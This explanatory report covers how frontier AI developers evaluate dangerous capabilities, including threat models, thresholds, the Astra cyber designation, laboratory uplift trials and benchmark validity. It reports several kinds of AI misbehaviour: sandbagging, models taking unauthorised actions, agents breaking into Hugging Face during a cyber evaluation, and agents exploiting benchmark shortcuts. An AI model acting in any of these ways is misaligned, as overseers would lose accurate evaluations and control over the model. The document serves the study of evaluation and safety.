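# How frontier AI developers evaluate capabilities, elicit performance and use external evaluators

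## What capability evaluations are for and who carries them out

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do in a given domain. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, run these tests to find out whether a model could contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems or automating AI research. The results help a company decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections.

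OpenAI made one such decision in 2026, while testing an unreleased model named Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the most serious level of cyber capability in the company's rules. It kept testing the model but paused any other internal work on it that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the level, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI released Astra two days later but reserved the most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

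Several kinds of evidence supported that conclusion. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of tasks in which a model must turn known software flaws into working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). OpenAI worried that the tasks or their solutions had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. On this set, Astra took control of the target far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days, flaws that nobody had reported before. In tests led by human experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as a hardened browser opened a web file, and another that gave an ordinary user of a hardened operating system full control of the machine.

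A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The successes that OpenAI described in detail involve a browser, a browser engine and an operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether these results extended to "many" critical systems, and it reached the less commercially convenient conclusion.

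### From threat to decision

The rules that OpenAI applied are its safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published account of which capabilities it tests for and what happens if a model has them. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes the reasoning that these frameworks share.

Capability evaluation begins with threat modelling. Developers work with specialists, such as virologists or penetration testers, to determine who might try to cause a severe harm, which steps they would need to complete, and where such people usually fail. The developer uses the resulting threat scenarios to set a capability threshold, a level of capability fixed in advance at which further safeguards become mandatory. A typical threshold for weapons is the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical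 background make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Evaluations then provide evidence on whether a given model has reached the threshold, and therefore whether the developer must add safeguards.

A company that gets an ambiguous score shortly before a launch has a strong incentive to interpret it favorably. Setting a written threshold beforehand at least makes such an interpretation visible to outsiders. The company still has discretion, however, because it runs the tests, sets the threshold and may change it.

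Frameworks differ in what happens when a model crosses a capability threshold. Some developers list the safeguards the model must have. Others make a second assessment, of the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and decide on that basis. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model at High needs safeguards before deployment, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI adds the second requirement because a model with Astra's skills could do damage from inside the company by taking unauthorised actions, even with no malicious user involved.

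A model's safeguards are the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the filters that block them, and the monitors that watch what it does and can stop it. Testing whether safeguards hold is separate from capability evaluation, though both inform the release decision. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That result is evidence about how easily a stranger could get Astra to write exploits, not about whether it can write them.

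Evaluations can also show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, in which case the framework requires no further safeguards against that threat. For most models, this is the more important use. A test that misses a real capability therefore does more harm than one that exaggerates it, because the developer then releases the model without the protections it needs. Much of evaluation practice aims to avoid that mistake.

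### One task, tested in two ways

A short program can illustrate why a capability is easy to miss. The program copies whatever a user types into a 64-character space in memory without checking the length.

In a chatbot test, the evaluator shows the model the code and asks what is wrong with it. The model replies that overlong input will overflow into neighbouring memory. The test ends when a grader compares this reply with a reference answer. A correct reply shows that the model recognises a flaw that security textbooks cover.

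In an agent test, the evaluator runs the same program on an isolated practice machine and hides a random string of characters in a file that only the program can read. The model gets a command line and an instruction to retrieve the string. It has to find the running program, suspect the flaw without a hint, and crash the program with overlong input. It then has to work out from the crash which part of memory the input overwrote, and write an attack. The attack fails at first because the machine shuffles its memory addresses, so the model has to correct for that before it can open the file. This may take sixty commands. Security specialists call this kind of exercise capture-the-flag, where the flag is the hidden string. The evaluator scores it by checking whether the string the model returns matches the hidden one.

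A model can pass the first test and fail the second for reasons that have little to do with its knowledge of security. By the fortieth command it may have lost what it learned at the fifth, or the evaluator may have stopped it after twenty. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and retries. The budget is the tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), attempts, time and money that the model may use. Elicitation is the effort to draw out what the model can do, through a better harness, a larger budget, well-chosen prompts or further training. OpenAI points out in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that a harness that tracks progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task that it never completes in a simpler one.

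An agent's score reflects the combination of model, harness and budget. A pass is fairly strong evidence that the model has the capability, provided it did the work rather than happening to find a copy of the flag. A fail is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, because it shows only that the model did not succeed with this setup, and a determined attacker might have a better one.

The field distinguishes evaluations from assessments. An evaluation is an individual test and its result, such as a capture-the-flag exercise. An assessment is a wider judgement about a risk or a claim, which draws on several evaluations and on other evidence, such as expert opinion or a review of documents. Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench was the result of an evaluation. The conclusion that Astra met the Critical threshold was an assessment, which a reader can dispute while accepting the score.

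Developers publish both in a system card, the report that accompanies a model and includes its safety evaluations. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model, and revised it three times before the end of the month. One revision corrected health benchmark scores that came from a misconfigured test, and another added caveats about how far the alignment results generalise. Anyone who relies on a system card should note the date of the version they read.

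### Who does the testing

Teams inside the companies do most of the work. They see a model first and can test it at several points in its training. Their position is awkward because their findings may delay a product that their colleagues have spent months building. The Forum's report therefore lists separation between the people who assess a model and the people who develop it among the things a company should consider. It can be hard to tell from outside how secure these teams are. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which introduced the company's safety framework. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

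An external evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's own tests. Two private organisations appear often in the system cards of the large companies. METR, a research nonprofit in California, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long the tasks would take a skilled person. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for deceptive behaviour, including sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Since GPT-5 in 2025, both have had access to the reasoning traces of OpenAI's models, which are the running notes a model produces as it works.

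Governments have built their own capacity to evaluate models. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the government's science and technology department, tests models for dangerous capabilities such as carrying out cyberattacks. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Both were originally called the AI Safety Institute, and older documents use that name.

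The Frontier Model Forum, whose report supplied the chain above, names three tasks for itself: identifying good practice and supporting standards, advancing research, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers. It does not list testing models among them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023, as The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023) reported, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Membership* page listed these six companies in June 2025, and its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), from that December, still included Amazon and Meta. To join, a company must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing their risks, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a deployment, and commit to at least three years of financial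 support. The Forum's reports describe its own members' practices, so they are well informed, but the Forum also has a stake in how those practices are seen.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that these three founders plan a separate standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

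### How the practice developed

Before 2024, evaluation mostly meant asking a model questions and judging its answers. In July 2024, the examples in the Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* were still of this kind. The brief warned, for instance, that a model may respond differently to a question about making an explosive device than to one about homemade fireworks, and recommended that evaluators vary their wording. The advice is sound, but it is based on the assumption that the danger lies in what a model tells someone.

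The frameworks slightly predate that brief. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Anthropic's original policy tied each level of capability to a set of required protections, which it called AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

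In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul, publicly promising what only a few had made a practice of before. They agreed to define thresholds of intolerable risk, assess their models against them and publish a framework explaining how. By April 2025 all six members of the Forum had a framework. Besides the two already named, these were Google's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework. (OpenAI has since added a separate document with the same name as Microsoft's.) The frameworks began as voluntary documents, and Anthropic (2026) still describes its own that way, but GovAI notes that they have served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

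Meanwhile, models became able to use tools and work for hours, and tests of single answers no longer captured what mattered about them. The titles in the Forum's *Publications* reflect this shift. Its first brief, in October 2023, explained red teaming, and by June 2026 it was writing about security practices for AI agents. Cyber scores rose fastest. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised for programming, scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A better harness or a larger budget can account for part of such a rise. OpenAI nevertheless began to plan as though each new model might reach High, treated one as High for the first time in February 2026, and had its first Critical model seven months later.

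Agentic tests can be dangerous to run in a way that questionnaires are not. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to harden the infrastructure.

The frameworks are changing too, so a claim that a developer "followed its framework" means little without a version number. Anthropic adopted a substantially new version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Version 3.4 centres on a safety roadmap and a series of risk reports, and moves the notes on AI Safety Levels to an appendix. OpenAI judged Astra under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. In August 2026, between the first warning about Astra and the final designation, OpenAI said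 it was rewriting that document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so its next model may be judged against a different definition of Critical.

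## Choosing what to test and how thoroughly

Safety frameworks name the capabilities that worry developers, but phrases like "significantly help" are too vague to test directly. Evaluators have to break them down into questions they can answer by experiment, then decide how much effort to put into each. The options range from an automated comparison that takes a few days to a laboratory trial that takes months and may still be inconclusive.

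### From a threat to a testable question

Threat modelling starts with the harm and works backwards. The Frontier Model Forum sets out the process in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, a February 2026 report. Developers collect the worst plausible outcomes, drawing on past disasters such as the NotPetya malware and on surveys and workshops with specialists. They turn each outcome into a scenario that specifies the attacker, the techniques and the likely damage. Some steps in a scenario are bottlenecks, where attackers usually get stuck. A model that gets people past a bottleneck adds more danger than one that speeds up what they could already do.

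In one biological scenario, someone with a general scientific education but almost no laboratory experience wants to produce a virus from its published genetic sequence. They have to obtain equipment and materials, keep cells alive, assemble DNA correctly and get the cells to make the virus. A virologist reviewing the scenario might expect the novice to fail because they don't know what to do, or because they know but lack the hands-on skill to do it. Biologists call this skill tacit knowledge, and people usually acquire it by working next to someone who has it. A test of written answers can cover the information the novice lacks but provides little evidence about tacit knowledge.

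Which attackers a developer considers matters as much as which steps it tests. Amazon's cyber threshold concerns a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, while Microsoft's highest level covers both low-skilled people and well-resourced experts. Most frameworks focus on people with little skill. The Forum acknowledges that they rarely discuss what highly skilled and well-funded groups could do with a model, even though these groups may be able to do the most harm. A developer that tests only novices learns little about how much the same model could help a trained virologist.

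After writing the scenario, the developer matches each bottleneck to an evaluation that could show whether the model removes it. The developer also has to revisit the scenario as attackers change their methods, because a step that stops people today may become easy with new tools.

### Three types of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's April 2025 report divides assessments into three types, which differ mainly in how directly they address the threat. In red teaming, which appears in the table, experts play the attacker and probe the model themselves.

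| Type | What a reassuring result supports | Usual tests | Time | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability assessment | The model is no more dangerous than one the developer already considers safe | Automated benchmarks in biology, programming and general science | Days | The benchmarks miss a new ability, or every recent model gets a near-perfect score |
| Bottleneck assessment | The model cannot supply a skill that the attacker needs | Expert-level questions and tasks, red teaming, sometimes trials with people | A few days to a couple of weeks | The attacker can do without the skill, or gets it from another tool |
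| Threat simulation | The model adds little to the attacker's chances across a large part of the scenario | Trials of people with and without the model, complete attacks on practice systems | Months, for a laboratory trial | Too few people succeed to reveal an effect, or the simulation leaves out real obstacles |

A developer would normally start with the cheapest type of evaluation and move on to a more expensive one if the results aren't reassuring. In practice, companies often run several types at once. Bottleneck assessments and threat simulations also aren't always distinct. For example, a trial in which novices attempt one laboratory technique could count as either.

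### When an older model is a good enough guide

Suppose the developer plans to release a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. It tests both models on LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical biology research tasks, and WMDP, a set of questions about weapons-related knowledge. The new model scores consistently lower. If the developer had good reason to think the older model could not help the novice in the scenario, the weaker one probably can't either, and no laboratory test is needed.

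A developer can also clear a new model because it is similar to an older one that was cleared, as long as the new model has any safeguards that the earlier decision depended on, such as a filter that blocks questions about pathogens. If the decision depended on such a filter, the comparison would not justify publishing the new model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

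Deciding how thoroughly to test a new model is harder when it scores higher than any model the developer has cleared. The Forum suggests considering how far the model is from the threshold. A modest gain is acceptable far below the threshold, even if the measurement is quite wrong, but close to it a few extra points on a benchmark might mean a real step towards helping a novice. Many developers therefore decide in advance how large an improvement, or how much time since the last full assessment, will trigger a new one. The time limit is useful because small improvements can add up over a series of models, leaving the latest far better than the last one the developer examined in depth.

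A relative assessment can also miss a new ability when total scores go down. For example, a model that can interpret photographs may score lower than its rivals on general science questions but still be the only one that can look at a picture of a dying cell culture and suggest what went wrong. Comparing text benchmark scores would not reveal this ability. The Forum proposes asking specialists whether the new ability removes a bottleneck, and testing it separately if it might.

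### Testing the skill the attacker lacks

For a new flagship model, the developer has to ask whether it can supply what the novice is missing. In a bottleneck assessment, if a step is truly necessary and neither the novice nor the model can manage it, the attack fails however well the model handles the rest. One solid negative result is therefore enough to reassure the developer, but a positive result removes only one obstacle, and other steps may still stop the attack.

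A model's failure at one step is reassuring only if that step is necessary. The Forum gives the example of inventing a new biological threat, which experts agree is a bottleneck. A model that is bad at this could still help someone carry out an existing idea. Two models that each fail the test could also be used together, one for the plan and the other for the technical detail.

The developer also has to decide what counts as a fail, and often uses expert performance as the threshold. If a novice with the model does much worse than a specialist with a doctorate, the developer concludes that the bottleneck remains. This assumes that people well below expert level pose no serious risk. Developers often run these tests on a low-refusal model, a version with reduced safety restrictions, to avoid mistaking a refusal for inability.

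By early 2025, the question-based version of this test was no longer reassuring. METR (2026) recounts that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had been scored on four of the eight sets of tasks, and the novices with models beat them on three of those.

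The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. The usual practice is to test the model and infer what a person could do with it, but a benchmark may overstate how much the model helps a novice, who might not ask the right question or trust the right answer.

Automated tests are becoming more like real laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which an agent has to interpret raw experimental data. This is a more relevant test than a quiz about viruses, because interpreting a failed experiment is a plausible bottleneck, but it doesn't measure hands-on laboratory skill.

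The Forum mentions that when a model has passed every test of this kind, the developer can treat it as dangerous and apply the safeguards. This is usually faster than establishing whether the model is actually dangerous. The developer needs a trial with people when it wants to claim that novices would still fail, or when it has to know how large the added risk is.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

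An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public study of this kind in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then gave 76 randomly chosen participants internet access only, and gave the other 77 access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well. These models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

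For eight weeks, from June to August 2025, the participants came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions. They had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and nobody taught them to use the equipment. The five tasks were measuring liquids with a pipette, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production formed the core sequence, which stands in for producing a dangerous virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

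Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence. If one more person in the model group had succeeded, the two rates would have been nearly equal.

Because the counts are so small, the difference between the groups is uncertain. By Wilson's method, which suits rare events, the true success rate could plausibly lie between 2.0% and 12.6% in the model group, and between 2.8% and 14.5% in the internet group. Newcombe's method combines these ranges into an interval around the observed difference of −1.4 percentage points. For the upper limit, it takes the distance from the model group's rate to the top of its range and the distance from the internet group's rate to the bottom of its range, then adds the square root of the sum of their squares to the observed difference: −1.4 + √(7.4² + 3.8²) = 6.9. The lower limit uses the opposite ends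 of the ranges and subtracts: −1.4 − √(3.2² + 7.9²) = −9.9. The resulting 95% interval, from −9.9 to +6.9 points, matches the one Hong and colleagues report.

The interval excludes the very large effect that the researchers had planned for. They expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a gap of 21.6 points. The interval also excludes the 15-point gap that forecasters in a companion study expected, with rates of 12% and 27%.

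The result does not exclude a doubling of the success rate. An increase of 6.9 points from a base of 6.6% would mean that about 13.5% of novices succeed. The result is compatible with a success rate in the model group between a quarter and 2.6 times that of the internet group. Hong and colleagues calculate that with so few successes they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would correspond to about 12% of the model group succeeding. A new trial with the same error rates as the original plan would need about 350 people in each group to detect a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

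So a developer could cite the trial as evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models let most novices produce a virus, but not as proof that the models made no difference. A doubling matters for a threat in which one success may be catastrophic.

The individual tasks are more informative because more people completed them. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). The model group's successes also came about six days sooner on average. Participants with models had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked.

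Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in individual skill. They estimated that access to language models would multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), which suggests modest help but is compatible with none. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned beforehand. The same analysis puts the ratio for the whole core sequence at only 1.32, so it would be wrong to multiply the single-task estimate across three steps and conclude that a novice becomes almost three times as likely to finish.

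Some features of the trial would tend to make an attack look easier than it is, because participants did not have to find a laboratory or buy materials, and the DNA assembly was simpler than real work. Others would tend to make it look harder, because a motivated attacker could take more than eight weeks and might be better at using models than these students, 40% of whom never uploaded a picture. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

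The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the study and had a representative on its advisory board, which authorised publication. The Forum's member companies would benefit from a finding that their models are harmless. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance and kept the assessors blind to the groups, which reduces the risk of bias. After the trial ended, they relaxed the criterion for successful virus production because participants had received too little DNA to meet the original one, but they did this before they knew who was in which group.

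### Whether the result still holds

The trial used models from mid-2025. Participants got access to GPT-5 only on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early November 2026. Whether newer models would change the outcome depends on why the older ones helped so little.

If the novices failed because laboratory work takes practice, a better model would not help much. Some evidence supports this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. People who used the models more intensively were not clearly more successful at cell culture, and the model group became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping.

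The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Hong and colleagues found that in the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and the participants could not tell. For the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial's transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They conclude that incorrect advice was frequent, so lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. A 2026 model recommended the right DNA fragments and assembly method where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong ones.

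This makes the 2025 result a poor guide to current models, at least for DNA assembly. Only another trial could show whether novices would now succeed, since someone who receives correct instructions still has to carry them out.

Even with a clear result, the developer must still work out what it means for the world, and one approach is to ask forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. That estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it makes sense for risk to rise less than uplift if an attacker faces obstacles outside the laboratory that the model doesn't remove.

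Such trials are also too slow to use in deciding whether to release a model. Participants spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. The Forum proposes running these studies periodically to learn about the risk from models in general, and using the results to calibrate cheaper tests. For example, the 2025 trial suggests that models can outscore experts on virology questions without giving novices a large advantage in the laboratory. But with only one such trial, nobody knows what score would indicate a large advantage.

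### When testing happens

Large developers train too many models to assess them all in depth. Some first check how much computing a training run will use and exempt runs below a set limit. A small model trained mainly on biological sequences would not be exempt, because its size is a poor guide to what it can do in that field. Research and assessment teams also look for planned changes that could cause a jump in capabilities, such as a new architecture, a more efficient algorithm or the ability to handle images. Developers usually do not run the full process on models they expect to remain well below the frontier.

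During training, developers watch for leading indicators, which are measurements that take little effort to run and may signal a change in capability early. One is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token in a text. A sharp fall in perplexity on scientific papers could mean that the model is learning more biology than its predecessors did. Ordinary benchmarks can serve the same purpose once the model can answer questions. Nobody can yet reliably infer real-world abilities from these numbers, so developers look for departures from the usual pattern. A surprisingly low score also needs investigating, since it may come from a broken test or from sandbagging.

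If the indicators rise sharply, the developer can bring forward the detailed tests, tighten security for the rest of the training run and restrict who may use the model. The urgency depends on the threat. The novice in the biological scenario needs access to the model, so the developer can finish testing shortly before release. A model that might act on its own, deceive its developers or be worth stealing is already a risk inside the company, so the developer has to test for these capabilities before employees use the model widely, as OpenAI's rules for the Critical level imply.

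The model keeps changing after an early test, so a team that tests a snapshot from the middle of training has to show that later training did not add anything important. Some developers try to do this with automated checks, but the Forum says these are not yet reliable. Its cyber report describes testing before and after the developer adds safety measures, and as close to deployment as possible.

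If early results look harmless, a developer can allow some external use before the assessment ends, either by letting red teamers or trusted partners try the model or by limiting how many requests each user can make. This is reasonable for threats that require many users or long access, but it offers less protection against a single severe failure that comes without warning.

### Days, weeks and longer tasks

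The Forum's April 2025 report estimates that a relative capability assessment takes days. A bottleneck assessment of a model close to a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the team receives the model, or longer if the findings need more investigation. That estimate excludes the time needed to build the tests and to measure how well people do on them.

Those figures date from when many tests still consisted of questions. Suppose a bottleneck assessment now has 100 tasks, each taking an agent 12 hours, and the team runs every task five times. That is 6,000 hours of running time, or two and a half days on 100 machines in parallel, which fits comfortably. If the team then restarts after fixing a fault in the harness, and later repeats the runs with better tools, the running time alone grows to more than a week. Reading the 500 transcripts from a single round at half an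 hour each would take six people a full working week.

On these assumed numbers, two weeks is enough for a team with plenty of computing power and staff if little goes wrong, though the schedule is tightest for the models that need the most careful testing. A smaller team would have to run fewer attempts, read only a sample of the transcripts or skip the second round of elicitation, any of which would make it more likely to miss a capability.

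In September 2026, the Forum's publication list showed no newer edition of the general report. The Forum's cyber report of February 2026 gives no new estimates, but it calls for more work. It recommends using training compute as a first filter and then comparing the model with a reference model. For models that need closer attention, it lists five bottleneck tasks: planning an attack, discovering a zero-day, developing complex malware, gaining further access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target without help. Under the report's recommendations, the developer should check whether the model does these tasks significantly better than other available resources.

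An autonomous attack on a hardened target can run for many hours. A system card's bottleneck assessment is easier to judge if the card states when the testers received the model, how many times they ran the longest tasks, and whether they had time to repeat them after fixing the setup.

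## Building the tests and the environment they run in

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model could help a novice who is trying to produce a virus work out why an experiment failed. The developer needs tasks that test this skill, specialists to compare the model with, and a reliable way to mark the answers. If the model will use tools, the developer also needs an environment that the model can't leave. A mistake in any of these can make a dangerous model look safe, and the developer can't detect the mistake from the score alone.

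### Defining what the test measures

The construct is the skill or concept that a test should measure. A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the construct. "Virology" is too broad a construct to be useful. A much better one is "diagnosing a failed cell culture from a written protocol and photographs, at the level of a working virologist", because the test writer then knows to include images and leave out questions about viral genetics. It also limits what the developer can claim from the score, which would not show whether the model can plan an experiment.

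A model may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being measured. If the test requires answers in a strict machine-readable format, a model that correctly identifies the cause of a problem but misplaces a bracket gets no credit. The evaluator can measure formatting separately or let the model try again.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Pairs of reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate. They also describe academic benchmarks, not the private tests that developers use for dangerous capabilities, which outsiders can rarely inspect.

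The tasks in a test are a sample of all the tasks that require the skill, and a biased sample gives a misleading score. About 39% of the benchmarks in the review relied at least partly on whatever material was easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers. Textbook examples of failed experiments pose a similar problem because they tend to have a single, tidy cause. A better approach is to list the main kinds of failure that occur in real laboratories and draw cases at random from each.

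### Multiple-choice, open-ended and agentic tests

The developer could present each failed culture as a multiple-choice question with four possible causes. A computer can mark thousands of answers at almost no cost, but the model only has to recognise the right cause, and it can guess. If it recognises the cause in a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average, so a score of 60% corresponds to recognising about 47% of the causes. The format is also unrealistic, because a novice in a laboratory has no list of causes to choose from. A low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that can't pick the right cause from a list probably won't produce it without one.

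In an open-ended version, the model has to diagnose what went wrong and decide what to check next, which is closer to what the novice needs. Marking is harder because several answers may be acceptable, and a fluent answer may contain one error that would ruin the experiment.

An agentic version would give the model the raw images, the laboratory notes and some analysis software, and ask it to find the fault. Success on this version is the best evidence of the three that the model could do the work in practice, but a failure may be due only to the harness or the budget. Each run may take hours, so an agentic test usually has far fewer tasks.

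Agentic tests also have more parts that can break. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound test. The first, task validity, is that an agent should be able to complete the task if and only if it has the capability being tested. The second, outcome validity, is that the scoring should register a success if and only if the agent completed the task.

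Zhu and colleagues found that τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, violated the first condition. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Seven of the ten popular benchmarks they examined had problems with task validity, and seven had problems with outcome validity. On SWE-Lancer, a set of programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them.

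Simple checks catch many of these faults. Evaluators can write a program that solves each task to prove that a solution exists. They can also wipe the machine between runs so that agents can't read correct answers left in memory, as was possible in one benchmark. In pilot runs, they can look for agents that keep failing easy tasks, which may be impossible, or that succeed only on hard ones, perhaps by finding a shortcut. When Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, they removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points.

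### Difficulty and human baselines

A test is most informative when its difficulty is close to the level the developer cares about. If every model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, the scores can't separate them. Test writers are not very good at judging difficulty for models. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on three benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST issued in February as AI 800-3. One benchmark was GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the models found the questions. Trying a draft test on existing models is therefore safer than relying on the writers' labels.

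The developer also needs to know how well people do on the test, because a model's score of 60% could be poor or could be better than most specialists manage. The Frontier Model Forum lists several choices that affect a human baseline: the participants' expertise, their time limit, whether they can look things up, and what they earn for doing well. For example, virologists given ten minutes per question and no internet access will do worse than they would with an afternoon and a search engine.

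The choice of experts for a human baseline, and the conditions they work under, can determine whether a model passes. If the developer treats expert performance as the threshold for danger, tired and poorly paid experts will set it too low and cause false alarms. A handful of world-class specialists may set it so high that a model could outperform most working virologists and still count as "below expert level".

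A human baseline is itself an estimate. If 12 virologists average 65% on a test and their scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the average score of similar virologists runs from about 57% to 73%. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed had any human baseline.

### Checking the grader

Most benchmarks check whether an answer matches a reference answer exactly. That works for the hidden string in a capture-the-flag exercise but not for a diagnosis, which a model can phrase in many ways. Searching for a key phrase allows more variation in wording, but if the phrase is "contamination", it can reward an answer that says the cause is *not* contamination, or one that lists every possible cause.

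Evaluators therefore often have a second language model mark the answers against a rubric. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends validating automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It also treats automation as a choice to justify in each case, since evaluators may drift towards measuring whatever a machine can mark.

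A grader can agree closely with human markers and still give a misleading score. For example, a grader might accept 10% of wrong answers and reject 5% of correct ones. If half of a model's answers are correct, the grader agrees with the humans 92.5% of the time and gives a score of 52.5%, which is close to the truth. If only 20% are correct, it gives a score of 27% (0.95 × 20% + 0.10 × 80%), which is about a third too high. Evaluators should therefore report the two error rates separately. Rejecting correct answers is the more serious error when the developer wants to show that a model lacks a capability.

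The human markers need checking too, because specialists may disagree about what counts as a good diagnosis. If two specialists mark the same answers independently, their level of agreement shows how closely a machine's marks could be expected to match a specialist's.

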